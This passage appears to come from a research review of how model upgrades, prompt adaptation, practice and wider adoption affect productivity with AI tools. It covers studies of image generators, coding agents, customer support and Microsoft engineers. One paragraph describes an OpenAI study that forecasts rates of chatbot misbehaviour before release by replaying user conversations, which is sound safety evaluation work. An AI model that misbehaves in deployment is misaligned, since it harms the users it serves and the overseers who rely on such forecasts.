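The size of AI's overall benefit is also uncertain. Merali reports that AI raised earnings per minute by 81 percent, but it cut the average time by only 143 seconds out of about 27 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. A few people who finish in five minutes can greatly raise average earnings per minute while barely lowering the average time. Lijo prefers to compare total hours, which would favour the smaller figure. Merali uses the 81 percent, and 8 percent a year on top of it, to forecast that AI will add about 20 percent to US productivity over a decade, so the forecast depends on both of the paper's less reliable numbers.

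The effect of compute was clearer in an earlier experiment. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a paper with the same main title, had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in compute made them 12.3 percent faster, about twice the later estimate, and improved their grades. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. Language models are unusually well suited to translation, and their drafts need little steering, so a better model may directly improve the result.

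### The Copilot upgrade of 2022

The third study is older and concerns a much weaker tool. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, launched in October 2021. It supported the programming language Python but not R, for business reasons. In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024) matched 1,187 free, volunteer-maintained Python packages with as many similarly active R packages and compared their quarterly commits (saved changes to the code). Copilot raised commits by 28 to 40 percent, depending on the method.

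In June 2022 GitHub replaced the model behind Copilot with a better one. Yeverechyahu and colleagues estimated how much the upgrade added to the effect of Copilot's launch. Python packages had gained about 5.6 commits a quarter from the launch, and they gained about 2.1 more after the upgrade, or 12 percent of the 17 commits that a typical package had received before Copilot. Nearly all of the additional commits maintained existing code. Under one way of classifying commits, maintenance rose by 0.95 a quarter, while the increase in development of new code was small enough to be chance. The same pattern appeared when they compared Rust, which Copilot supported, with Haskell, which it did not.

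The 12 percent can't be attributed to the better model alone. The upgrade came just as Copilot's technical preview, which lasted three quarters, ended and the tool became more widely available. Early users had also had up to nine months of practice by then. A comparison with R can't separate the effect of the better model from the effects of more users and more experience. Yeverechyahu and colleagues found larger effects when they left out the preview period, and they thought wider adoption was a likely reason. They also counted commits by package, without knowing who had used Copilot, so some of the extra commits could have come from new contributors.

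### Why the three studies differ

| | Hua | Merali | Yeverechyahu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the work | The developers | The researcher | Volunteers |
| Outcome | Merges | Minutes and grades | Commits |
| Change in model | One step at a time | Many steps, 13 models | One step |
| Time with the new model | Three days to two weeks | One practice attempt | About two quarters |
| What else changed | Usage caps, a harness fault | Some workers had no AI | Wider access, more practice |
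| Estimated effect | About zero on the merge rate, +2.4% a week on the count | 8% less time per year of progress | +12% commits |

The estimates disagree less than they seem to. New Opus models came out about eight weeks apart in 2026. At Merali's 8 percent a year, eight weeks of progress would save 1.3 percent of the time on a task. If developers used all the saved time to make more pull requests, the weekly count would rise by about 1.3 percent, which is less than Hua's estimate of 2.4 percent and far too small for that study to detect. The merge rate should not change, because finishing a pull request sooner doesn't make its author more likely to accept it.

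The results also differ because of how the work was chosen. Merali's participants had to do a task on which a model could help, so a better model could make a visible difference. Developers and volunteers pick their own tasks and can leave out the ones on which a better model would have made a difference. However, Merali's 26-minute tasks are too short to show the advantage of a model that is better at sustained work, so the experiment could understate what the newest models add to work that lasts for days.

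The time people have had with the tools may matter most. In the survey *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a large majority of developers said they handed over more work as they gained experience with agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found a similar trend in the use of Codex, based on an AI classifier's estimates of how long an experienced person would need for each request. In December 2025, about 35 percent of active individual users sent at least one request estimated to take a person an hour or more, and requests grew substantially more complex after that. Better models and more practice could both have contributed. But the growth took months, and Hua's comparisons end after a week or two. Developers who give a new model the same work as the old one in its first week may be giving it quite different work by the time it is replaced.

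## How much of an upgrade's gain depends on users changing what they ask for?

People who get a better model can keep using their old instructions or learn to write different ones. Studies of an upgrade's first weeks mostly measure the gain with the old instructions. To find out what different ones would add, researchers can use replay, which means running people's old instructions on the new model, and compare the results with those of people who learned to write instructions on the new model. Jahani and colleagues did this in two experiments with image generators and published the combined results in 2026.

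### Copying a picture in ten tries

In December 2023, Jahani and colleagues asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. In mid-2025, they asked another 1,857 people to design logos. They preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand, and recruited participants from the general public through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies.

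Participants typed instructions, or prompts, into a chat window and saw the pictures that resulted. They had up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Everyone earned $4, and people whose best picture ranked in the top fifth earned another $8. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three systems, without saying which:

- DALL-E 2, an older image generator from OpenAI
- DALL-E 3, its more capable successor
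- DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting, where the language model GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before the image generator received it

DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts by default when other software calls it. The researchers tried to turn this off for the plain DALL-E 3 group by adding a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone, which reduced the rewriting but did not stop it completely.

None of the systems retained earlier prompts. The researchers told participants this, but scores still dipped on the second attempt, when many people referred back to their first prompt.

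The researchers scored each copy by using a neural network to turn the copy and the target into lists of numbers, then measuring how closely the lists matched. Because the same prompt can produce different pictures, they generated ten per prompt and averaged the scores.

In a 2025 draft by Jahani and colleagues, people using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24 percent longer. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words probably added detail rather than padding. The gap in scores widened by about 0.001 with each attempt.

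### Running the old prompts on the new model

Jahani and colleagues then ran both groups' prompts on both models. They reran each group's prompts on its original model too, and used only the new images, because some weeks had passed and suppliers can change a model without notice. The table gives the average score for each combination, relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| | Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | Prompts by DALL-E 3 users |
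|---|---|---|
| Run on DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 |
| Run on DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the better model produced a gain of 0.0084, or 51 percent of the total. Jahani and colleagues attribute another 0.0079, or 48 percent, to the different prompts that people wrote once they had DALL-E 3. They estimated the two figures separately, so the parts don't add up exactly. With DALL-E 2, the same new prompts produced a gain of only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. Longer descriptions seem to help only when the model can act on the details.

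In the terms used for the accountancy firm, the model effect is 0.0084, the learning effect is 0.0020 and the interaction is 0.0060. Most of the 0.0079 that the paper credits to prompts is therefore interaction. Averaging over the two possible orders of change, model first or prompts first, would attribute about 70 percent of the gain to the model and 30 percent to the prompts.

The estimate of "half" is also imprecise. The paper's significance test implies that the prompts contributed between 0.001 and 0.015, or roughly 6 to 90 percent of the total gain. With a different measure of similarity, the model accounted for 54 percent of the gain and the prompts for 45 percent. After adjusting for each target's difficulty, the shares were 43 and 56 percent. These checks reuse the same participants, so they don't narrow the range.

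The prompts for the two models also came from different people. Those who used DALL-E 3 had not spent the session on DALL-E 2, so they had no habits from it to unlearn. The insurer's handlers would have months of habits from the old model. The experiment estimates how much suitable prompts improve results on the new model, which may be more than experienced users of the old model would gain in their first sessions.

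### Designing a logo

In the second experiment, each participant worked from a short brief. One asked for a logo for a family-owned brewery in Vermont that included a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no target to copy, so GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, judged which of two logos fitted the brief better. It made nearly 21 million comparisons, and a statistical method turned the results into a score for each logo.

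People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.81 higher on this scale, or 0.57 standard deviations. Running the old prompts on DALL-E 3 produced 93 percent of that gain. The new prompts were again about a quarter longer, but they added only the other 7 percent, which could be due to chance.

Jahani and colleagues conclude that changing prompts matters when a task has a fixed target and matters much less when it is open-ended. Two tasks are limited evidence for this, especially as the researchers ran them 18 months apart and scored them differently. Prompts also had a small share of the logo gain largely because DALL-E 3 was so much better at logos. The better model added about 0.10 standard deviations in the copying task and 0.53 in the logo task. The new prompts added about 0.09 and 0.04, and the margins of error are wide enough for the true values to be equal.

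The logo scores depend on the judgments of one language model, GPT-4.1 nano. As a check, people also judged about 19,000 pairs, but they disagreed so much on many briefs that their answers couldn't settle whether the model judged well. If the model gives more weight to a polished finish than a client would, the experiment overstates what DALL-E 3 added.

In both tasks, the upgrade raised scores most at the low end. In the copying task, the gain there was about twice the gain at the high end, and most of that difference came from the model. The researchers found no clear sign that changing prompts helped strong and weak users by different amounts.

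### When software rewrites the prompt

Automatically rewriting prompts could in principle save users from having to adapt. In the copying task, it erased 58 percent of the gain from DALL-E 3, with a plausible range of 40 to 76 percent. GPT-4's rewrites often added details or changed the meaning, which makes it harder to match a particular picture. In the logo task, scores were 3.2 percent higher with rewriting, but the range runs from 5.6 percent lower to 12.1 percent higher, so the effect could be zero.

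The harness, the software around the model, rewrites the prompts. Participants didn't know this, so those whose copies kept missing the target had no reason to suspect the software. An insurer whose assistant expands short requests without telling users could lose part of an upgrade's gain in the same way, and comparing the models alone would not reveal the loss.

### A formula with capacity, skill and effort

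Jahani and colleagues also describe adaptation with a formula:

quality = 1 − e^(−*θsx*)

Here *θ* is the model's capacity, *s* is the user's skill at writing prompts, and *x* is the effort she puts in. Quality runs from 0 towards 1, a perfect copy, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Effort costs *k* per unit, mostly in time, and the user chooses the effort that makes quality minus cost as large as possible. At that point one more unit of effort would add exactly as much quality as it costs, so *θs* × e^(−*θsx*) = *k*. Solving for *x* gives

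best effort = ln(*θs*/*k*) / *θs*  and  best quality = 1 − *k*/*θs*

The table shows the result of a hypothetical upgrade that raises *θs* from 0.5 to 0.6, when effort is a large burden (*k* = 0.3) and when it is a small one (*k* = 0.05).

| | *k* = 0.3 | *k* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort with the old model | 1.02 | 4.61 |
| Quality with the old model | 0.400 | 0.900 |
| Quality with the new model, same effort | 0.458 | 0.937 |
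| Effort with the new model | 1.16 | 4.14 |
| Quality with the new model, new effort | 0.500 | 0.917 |
| Gain from the model | +0.058 | +0.037 |
| Gain from adaptation | +0.042 | −0.020 |

When effort is a heavy burden, the better model makes each unit more rewarding, so the user puts in 13 percent more and quality rises further. When effort is a light burden, she is already close to a perfect result, so she cuts her effort by 10 percent and accepts slightly lower quality than the new model could have given her. She is still better off, because she values the saved effort more than the 0.020 of quality she gives up.

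In the general expression given in an appendix to the draft, the adaptation term for a small improvement in capacity is proportional to 1 − ln(*θs*/*k*), which turns negative once *θs*/*k* passes e, about 2.72. Jahani and colleagues assume that *k* is close to zero, since typing another prompt takes little time, so their formula predicts that people put in less effort when the model improves. The draft said that effort rises with capacity, while the published paper says only that it may change.

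In the experiment, people with the better model wrote longer prompts, and those prompts raised quality. If extra effort really was easy for people to make, it can't account for the gain under the formula, so the prompts themselves must have improved. People may have learned which details DALL-E 3 could use, and the formula leaves out such learning because it holds skill fixed. If extra effort was hard, some of the gain could have come from it.

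The formula has a different problem when effort is more burdensome. With *k* = 0.3, the extra effort would have raised quality by 0.039 on the old model, almost as much as the 0.042 it adds on the new one. The replay found a much smaller benefit on DALL-E 2 than on DALL-E 3, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out nearly equal benefits. Jahani and colleagues describe the formula as illustrative and accept that the model and the prompts may interact in practice.

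### What carries over to text

These experiments cover a single upgrade. The 2025 experiment used the same two image generators as the 2023 one, so it provides no evidence about later models. An AI office assistant also keeps the earlier conversation in context, so a claims handler who gets a bad letter can ask for a shorter one that mentions the policy excess. The wording of her first request may therefore matter less than it did for someone describing a picture from scratch.

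Some evidence on wording comes from software with fixed prompts. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) tested prompts for a question-answering system moving from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced prompts that were clearly better than the one tuned for the old model. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) examined how coding agents are affected by revisions to Skills, which are folders of written instructions they can load. Older and newer generations of models gained similarly from the revisions, whereas DALL-E 2 gained almost nothing from prompts written for DALL-E 3. If workers' own instructions behave like these, an upgrade's gain may depend less on changing the prompt when the output is text than when it is pictures.

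A prompt that works well on average can still fail on particular items. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged how well documents matched search queries. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7 percent of the items that the older model had judged correctly. A prompt built around a detailed rubric led to many more such reversals in nearly every model family. The measured effect of changing the model therefore depends partly on which prompt the researcher holds fixed.

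Developers seldom adapt their prompts when a supplier forces them to switch models. In *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, only 8 percent of the relevant code changes modified prompts, and 4.5 percent mentioned any kind of evaluation. Most of these applications are in effect running their old prompts on a new model, and few of their developers seem to measure the result.

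OpenAI has used replay on a far larger scale, to forecast misbehaviour rather than output. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut conversations off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies to messages from GPT-5.2's users with its replies to its own users. The biggest forecast errors, including one by a factor of 21, came from differences between the simulation and the live product. The change in what users sent would have put the forecast for any type of misbehaviour off by a factor of at most about 2.5, which hints that requests don't change drastically from one release to the next. But rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence about the quality of the work, and the main analysis left out business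 accounts, the coding tool and conversations with attached files.

### When users ask for different work

In the image experiments, everyone had a set task, so people could change only how they described it. At work they can also give AI harder tasks, which can make a better model look worse, as it did for the handler who began using AI on complex claims. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows when this shift to harder tasks reverses a comparison between two models.

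In Li's hypothetical example, 100 people draft emails with an old model and another 100 with a new one. Both models write a usable routine email 90 percent of the time. For difficult emails, the new model succeeds 70 percent of the time and the old model 30 percent. The new model's routine emails are also more often excellent, which encourages people to trust it with something harder. Ten people in each group give up after a bad first draft. On the second request, 80 of the old model's remaining users ask for a routine email and 10 for a difficult one, while 10 of the new model's users ask for a routine email and 80 for a difficult one. The old model succeeds on 75 of its 90 requests, or 83 percent, and the new one on 65 of 90, or 72 percent.

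Li splits the 11-point fall into a performance effect and a composition effect. The new model would succeed on 79 of the old model's 90 requests, so better performance on the same work adds 4 points. The move to harder requests subtracts nearly 16. A manager who counted usable emails would prefer the old model, even though it completed only 3 difficult emails and the new one completed 56. If a difficult email is worth more than about 1.2 routine ones, the new model's users got more done in that round.

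Replay avoids this problem because it holds the requests fixed, but it can miss a gain altogether. Li points out that if users have learned never to ask for things an old model does badly, their old requests will include none of the work the new model does better. A live trial would also miss the gain until users tried such work again. This is consistent with Hua's finding that developers who got a stronger coding model didn't visibly change what they asked for.

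### Why agents are harder to replay

Each step a coding agent takes depends on what the previous one did. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a recorded session stops being relevant after a change of model. One model began a task, and at a chosen point either the same model or a different one took over. When a different model took over 30 percent of the way through, its first action differed from the recorded one in about three-quarters of cases. Only 3 to 8 percent of the remaining recorded steps still described a situation that occurred after the switch.

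Some of that was randomness, since only 27 to 74 percent of the steps stayed valid even when the same model continued. The models were also small and solved at most 3 percent of the tasks, so the study is better evidence about how sessions diverge than about how results change.

The person's side of the conversation has the same problem. A developer's sixth message responds to what the old agent just did, and may make no sense after the new agent's work. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) therefore replaced the developer with a language model that knew the person's stated requirements and decided when to follow up. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) similarly used a simulated user to run 58 recorded tasks on five models. Simulation keeps the conversation coherent, but it measures how the simulator adapts to a new model rather than how people do. Li warns that small differences between a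 simulator and a real person can grow over a long exchange.

People at work may adapt less than the participants in the image experiments did, since they don't earn a bonus for their best result out of ten. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that their habits were "sticky". The complexity of their messages rose by only 6 to 10 percent, and the share of tasks completed by 0 to 2 percent. This evidence is limited, because many of the users were looking up simple facts, which gives them little reason to refine a prompt, and because two human raters often disagreed about whether a task was complete. But if the insurer's handlers behave like these users, an upgrade will bring roughly the gain that replay measures, and any further gain will depend on someone showing them what the new model can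 do.

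## How much do people gain from practice with AI tools?

Measuring what practice adds requires comparing people who use the same model but have used it for different lengths of time. Conversations from a single week come close to allowing this, because everyone could choose from the same few models. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 and compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else.

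Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded, and the success rate was about 5 percentage points higher for long-standing users. Anthropic describes this as a 10 percent higher rate, which implies that roughly half of the newer users' conversations succeeded. Part of the gap came from differences in what the two groups asked for. People who had signed up a year earlier wrote prompts that required more education to understand, and they used Claude for personal matters in 38 percent of their conversations, compared with 44 percent for the newest users. When Anthropic compared only requests of the same narrow kind, such as building a financial model of a particular company, the gap fell to about 3 points. Also controlling for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation raised it to about 4.

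The choice of models changed slightly during the week when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and long-standing users may have switched to it sooner. But the 4-point figure already accounts for which model people used, so this probably explains little.

Data from a single week can't show whether anyone improved, though. For the insurer's handlers, the difference between early and late starters on one date was the gain from practice minus any advantage of starting later. Among Claude's users, the early starters probably had the advantage, because many were technical people whose work suited the tool. Anthropic argues that its adjustments rule out the simplest form of this advantage, that long-standing users bring easier tasks. The adjustments don't rule out that these users were always better at explaining what they wanted.

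As with the insurer's handlers, dropout could also produce the gap, but only if many people left. If half of all newcomers succeed in 60 percent of their conversations and the other half in 40 percent, 29 out of every 50 people in the weaker half would have to give up within six months to produce a 4-point gap.

The comparison could understate learning for other reasons too. It measures tenure from sign-up, so someone who opened an account in July and rarely used it counts as experienced, while someone new to Claude may have used ChatGPT for two years. The adjustments may also remove some real learning. People who learn what Claude does badly will stop asking for it, which raises their success rate, but the 3-point figure excludes gains that come from choosing different tasks.

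If all 4 points came from practice, long-standing users would succeed in about 8 percent more conversations from the same number of attempts. That would be useful, but it would explain only part of a gain as large as the insurer's.

### Two years of typing

Logs that follow the same people for years combine the effects of practice with those of changes in the tools, as the insurer's records do. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed monthly logs from 800 users of JetBrains code editors from October 2022 to September 2024. Half used JetBrains' AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and the other half never used it. The table shows the average monthly change in each group's activity.

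| Change per month | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |
| Debugging sessions | No clear trend | −0.46 |

By the end of the two years, a typical AI user was typing about 13,500 more characters a month than at the start, compared with about 1,700 more for a non-user. Characters typed are an odd measure of output because one purpose of an assistant is to save typing, and AI users were also deleting more. Still, the difference in trend is large, and it could have any of three causes.

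AI users may have learned to work faster with the assistant, but the assistant and its underlying models also changed during those years, and the people who adopted it may already have been on track to write more code. Sergeyuk and colleagues accept that AI users were more active to begin with, and that only random assignment could separate the tool's influence from the traits that lead people to adopt it. Subtracting the non-users' trend leaves 512 characters a month, which combines any effects of all three.

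The study's design makes selection a serious concern. Sergeyuk and colleagues sorted people into AI users and non-users by what they did in the last seven months, then fitted one straight line to the whole two years. That period starts a month before ChatGPT's release, so some of the AI users' growth may date from before they had an assistant. Some non-users could also have been using ChatGPT in a browser, which would weaken the comparison.

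In a separate survey of 62 developers who used AI tools, 82 percent thought the tools had made them more productive. Half said they edited their own code about as often as before, although the logs showed a steady rise in deletions by AI users. The survey and the logs covered different people, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that developers may not notice how their work is changing.

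### The first 50 hours

In METR's early 2025 trial, 16 programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI. They had expected it to cut the time per task by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) examined whether inexperience with the tools explained the slowdown.

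The 246 tasks averaged about two hours and came from projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots, most of them for tens or hundreds of hours, but only seven had used Cursor, the editor most developers chose for the trial. METR gave the developers a short training session first.

Becker and colleagues checked whether developers improved with practice. AI slowed the seven developers who already knew Cursor about as much as it slowed the others. The slowdown changed little when the researchers excluded up to the first eight tasks on which each developer was allowed to use AI. They also grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had spent in Cursor and found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours.

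The apparent time saving of about 25 percent after 50 hours of practice with Cursor came from one developer. After the paper appeared online, a second developer corrected their self-reported experience to over 100 hours in Cursor before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks moves the estimate to roughly zero.

The study didn't randomly assign experience, though, and 16 people are too few to reveal a modest learning effect. Even a real speed-up among heavy users would be hard to interpret because, as Becker and colleagues point out, people who rely on AI may become slower without it, which would make the tool look better by comparison.

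The headline result is also out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's later trial, with newer tools, points towards a speed-up. The miscalibration may outlast the slowdown. People who believe that AI is saving them time have little reason to learn when to put it aside, so hours of use may not improve their judgement unless something shows them their mistakes.

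### Customer support, with and without the assistant

Support workers who answer customers by chat get much quicker feedback, because the customer replies within minutes. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 of them, mostly in the Philippines, who gave technical support to customers of a large American software firm. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's early GPT models suggested replies and linked to the firm's technical documents. The supplier had trained it on past chats, labelled to show which came from the firm's best workers. Workers could edit or ignore its suggestions.

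Most workers who received the assistant got it between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each first had to attend a three-hour training session, and the supplier had only two trainers, so colleagues on the same team started at different times. Those still waiting served as a comparison group.

The assistant raised the number of problems that workers resolved per hour by 15 percent, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth gained 36 percent. The most skilled fifth gained nothing in output per hour, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Gains were also largest among people in their first month on the job, and those who had been there for over a year gained nothing. New workers without the assistant took eight to ten months to go from 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5, while those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months.

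Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this a learning curve, because the newcomers could have followed the assistant's suggestions without learning. If the assistant passed on what the best workers knew, a novice would benefit before any practice with it. The timing supports that reading, since the average gain was already large in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed level.

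Workers followed 38 percent of the assistant's suggestions on average. The fifth of workers who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month gained about 10 percent in output, and the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25 percent. Workers who ignored most of the advice at first came to follow more of it over those months. Workers with over a year in the job initially followed 30 percent of suggestions, against 37 percent for people who had been there less than three months, but the difference had disappeared five months later.

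The best workers increased their use of the tool's suggestions as quickly as everyone else, though the advice did nothing for their speed and slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that they may have come to rely on it too much. The average gain also stayed level while people followed more of the advice. Both findings weaken the interpretation that sceptics learned to trust a useful tool. A firm that tracks how often its staff accept AI suggestions could easily mistake more frequent use for greater skill.

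The supplier updated the model during the study, which might have confounded the results. Workers who joined later started on a newer version but gained about as much in their first month as earlier joiners. The updates therefore probably explain little of what happened after the first month.

### What the support workers kept

The assistant sometimes had outages lasting from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, an engineer crashed it by running a test. It normally made no suggestion in 30 to 40 percent of chats, but that morning the share rose to almost 100 percent. Workers must rely on their own knowledge during an outage, so their performance then separates the skill they have gained from the help the tool was giving them.

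Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured chat length because they could not see which individual chats had solved the problem. When the assistant was working, chats became 10 to 15 percent shorter immediately and stayed that way. During outages, workers who had had access to the assistant for only a month were not much faster than before it arrived, but those with three months of access were faster.

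Only workers who had followed the assistant's advice closely from the beginning were faster during outages than before they got it. Those who had often ignored the advice were no faster, no matter how long they had used the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think people learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted, so those who ignored a suggestion missed the chance to learn from it. But workers chose whether to follow the advice, so those who did may have been quicker learners anyway.

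The size of the outage effect is doubtful. The estimates imply that chats during outages were 15 to 25 percent shorter than before the assistant was introduced, a bigger reduction than when it was working. That would mean the assistant was slowing people down, which is hard to believe. Outages were rare and did not happen at random, so the chats in those hours may have been easier. The growth of the effect over time is more convincing than its size, because easier chats alone would not make the effect larger after three months than after one.

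These workers got better at customer support, which is different from getting better at using AI. If a firm switched off its assistant for a week to measure its value, the workers would still have the skills they had learned from it, so the firm would underestimate the assistant's contribution.

Other uses of AI may teach people less. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) gave computer science students either a coding agent or a chatbot and asked them to write a program and then extend it. Students with the agent were more productive but understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend. A support worker reads each suggestion and sends it, or something better, under her own name, while a student can accept an agent's program without reading it closely. The insurer's handlers may learn more if they edit the assistant's letters than if they just forward them.

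### Knowing the work and knowing the tool

An experienced user of AI may know the tool, the work or both. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines knowledge of the work, using about 400,000 sessions in the coding tool Claude Code by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how expert the person seemed at the task at hand, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never written Python can be rated an expert if she knows exactly which rules the script must enforce, while a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is rated a beginner.

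Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded, and counted a success as "verified" only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome of the session | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
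| Given up after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures come from comparing sessions in the same month, on the same subject and of similar value, so newer models explain little of the difference. Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels. Claude also took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice.

Working as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified successes 34 percent of the time and people in other jobs 29 percent. Both groups improved over seven months, but the five-point gap stayed the same. Newer models, more practice or both could have caused the improvement, and Anthropic's data don't separate them.

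The expertise rating is an imperfect measure of how well someone knows the work. Claude based it partly on how precisely the person gave directions and what they asked it to check, which are also signs of skill with AI. The rating also depended on whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person. Sessions that go badly probably contain more corrections of the person, so some of the "novices" may have been rated that way because their sessions failed.

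If the finding holds, it would help the insurer's finance director understand why some of her staff gain more than others. It would explain less of the 25 percent rise, because in January most of her handlers already knew about claims. Their expertise would have made the assistant more useful from the first week and would not have grown much by December.

Other evidence suggests that skill with the tool matters. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* studied 179 students at Texas A&M University who spent three days teaching themselves how language models work. Some could use only ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except a language model. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who gained most from ChatGPT, but students' own ratings, given before the study, of how well they used such tools did. Those with low ratings gained little or even did worse. Since the subject was language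 models, students who were used to working with them may also have started with an advantage in the material. The students were also learning something new, so they had little knowledge of it to draw on, whereas people using Claude Code usually had a job to finish.

In a very small industrial trial, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), neither AI experience nor robotics experience helped much. The engineers completed 3 of 12 tasks with a coding agent on the first day and 1 of 9 on the second, compared with 9 of 12 and 5 of 9 without it. The person with the most AI experience completed the only task finished with the agent on the second day, and the most experienced robotics engineer completed none. The engineers got past their early problems with operating the agent, but then found it hard to explain the task to it.

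Training can teach some of this quickly, at least as measured by prompt scores. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), professional developers spent an hour with an AI tutor that taught prompt writing. The average score of their prompts rose from 63.0 to 71.7, or 13.7 percent, with individual changes ranging from slightly negative to 38 percent. Years of programming experience barely predicted their starting scores. The scores came from an AI judge set up in the same way as the tutor's own evaluator, so the gain shows that the developers learned what the tutor taught, but not that their code improved.

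### What survives a change of model

Everyone in the long-standing group in Anthropic's February sample had signed up before Opus 4.5 came out. If their advantage came from practice, they did some of it on models that newer ones had since surpassed, and the skill was still useful. This evidence is indirect, because Anthropic did not follow the same people across models, and the advantage may have come from something other than practice.

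Knowledge of how to word a request seems to be less durable. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested popular prompting techniques, such as giving the model worked examples, on 218 programming problems. With newer GPT models, the techniques helped less than with older ones and sometimes did harm. Some of them still helped a lot with Alibaba's Qwen models.

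*Prompt Migration* (2025) reports almost the opposite. Its team moved an application from GPT-4 to newer models and found that GPT-4 had worked well with loosely worded instructions, while GPT-4.1 reached full accuracy only with explicit, structured ones. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. The two studies used different tasks and models, so both could be right, in which case users can't count on the next model needing less instruction than the last.

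A prompt tuned for one AI model often helps another model without changes, but it can also hurt. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) used software to tune prompts for one model at a time, then tested each prompt on the other models. Performance on chess puzzles improved in 31 of the 49 pairings and worsened in 16. A prompt tuned for a weaker model raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5 to 17.6 percent.

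These experiments test prompts without testing the people who write them. People can notice that an old technique has stopped working and drop it, though the programmers in METR's trial did not notice that AI was slowing them down. When a technique goes from helpful to harmful, the users who practised it most have the most to unlearn. Similarly, the expert in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model produces less on the first day with a better tool.

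## How much comes from wider use, and how much of it reaches the organisation's output?

If 20 of the insurer's 400 claims handlers became experts with the AI assistant and the other 380 never opened it, the office's output would hardly change. Wider use can raise output without a new model or any improvement in anyone's skill. Some of the best evidence on how use spreads and what it adds comes from Microsoft, which began offering coding agents to its engineers on a large scale in January 2026.

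### Who took up the agents at Microsoft

Microsoft's engineers could use GitHub's Copilot CLI, and some also had Claude Code. Both run in a text window, where the engineer types an instruction and the agent edits files and runs commands with little supervision. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that first use of Copilot CLI spread mainly through colleagues. An engineer whose direct manager had used it in the previous two weeks had 82 percent higher odds of trying it. The odds were 54 percent higher if at least a quarter of the people the engineer regularly exchanged code reviews with had used it. An 82 percent increase in odds raises a 10 percent chance of trying the tool in a given week to about 17 percent.

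Engineers who had used the older Copilot in their code editors on 60 or more days in the previous quarter had 83 percent higher odds of trying the new agent than those who had never used the older tool. But users of the older tool had 12 to 15 percent lower odds of sticking with the agent, which the study defined as using it on at least five of the first 14 days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suspect that they went back to the tool they knew. A firm that counts everyone who has ever logged in will overstate how many people use a tool.

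### What the 24 percent includes

To estimate what the agents added, Murphy-Hill and colleagues took active engineers who used one in the week of 5 January and asked how many pull requests they would have merged without it. They answered with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison engineers that matches the adopters' past output:

1. They sampled engineers who never used either agent, split them at random into ten groups, and averaged each group's merged pull requests per day.
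2. From the 461 days before the rollout, they worked out which mix of the ten averages best matched the adopters' output.
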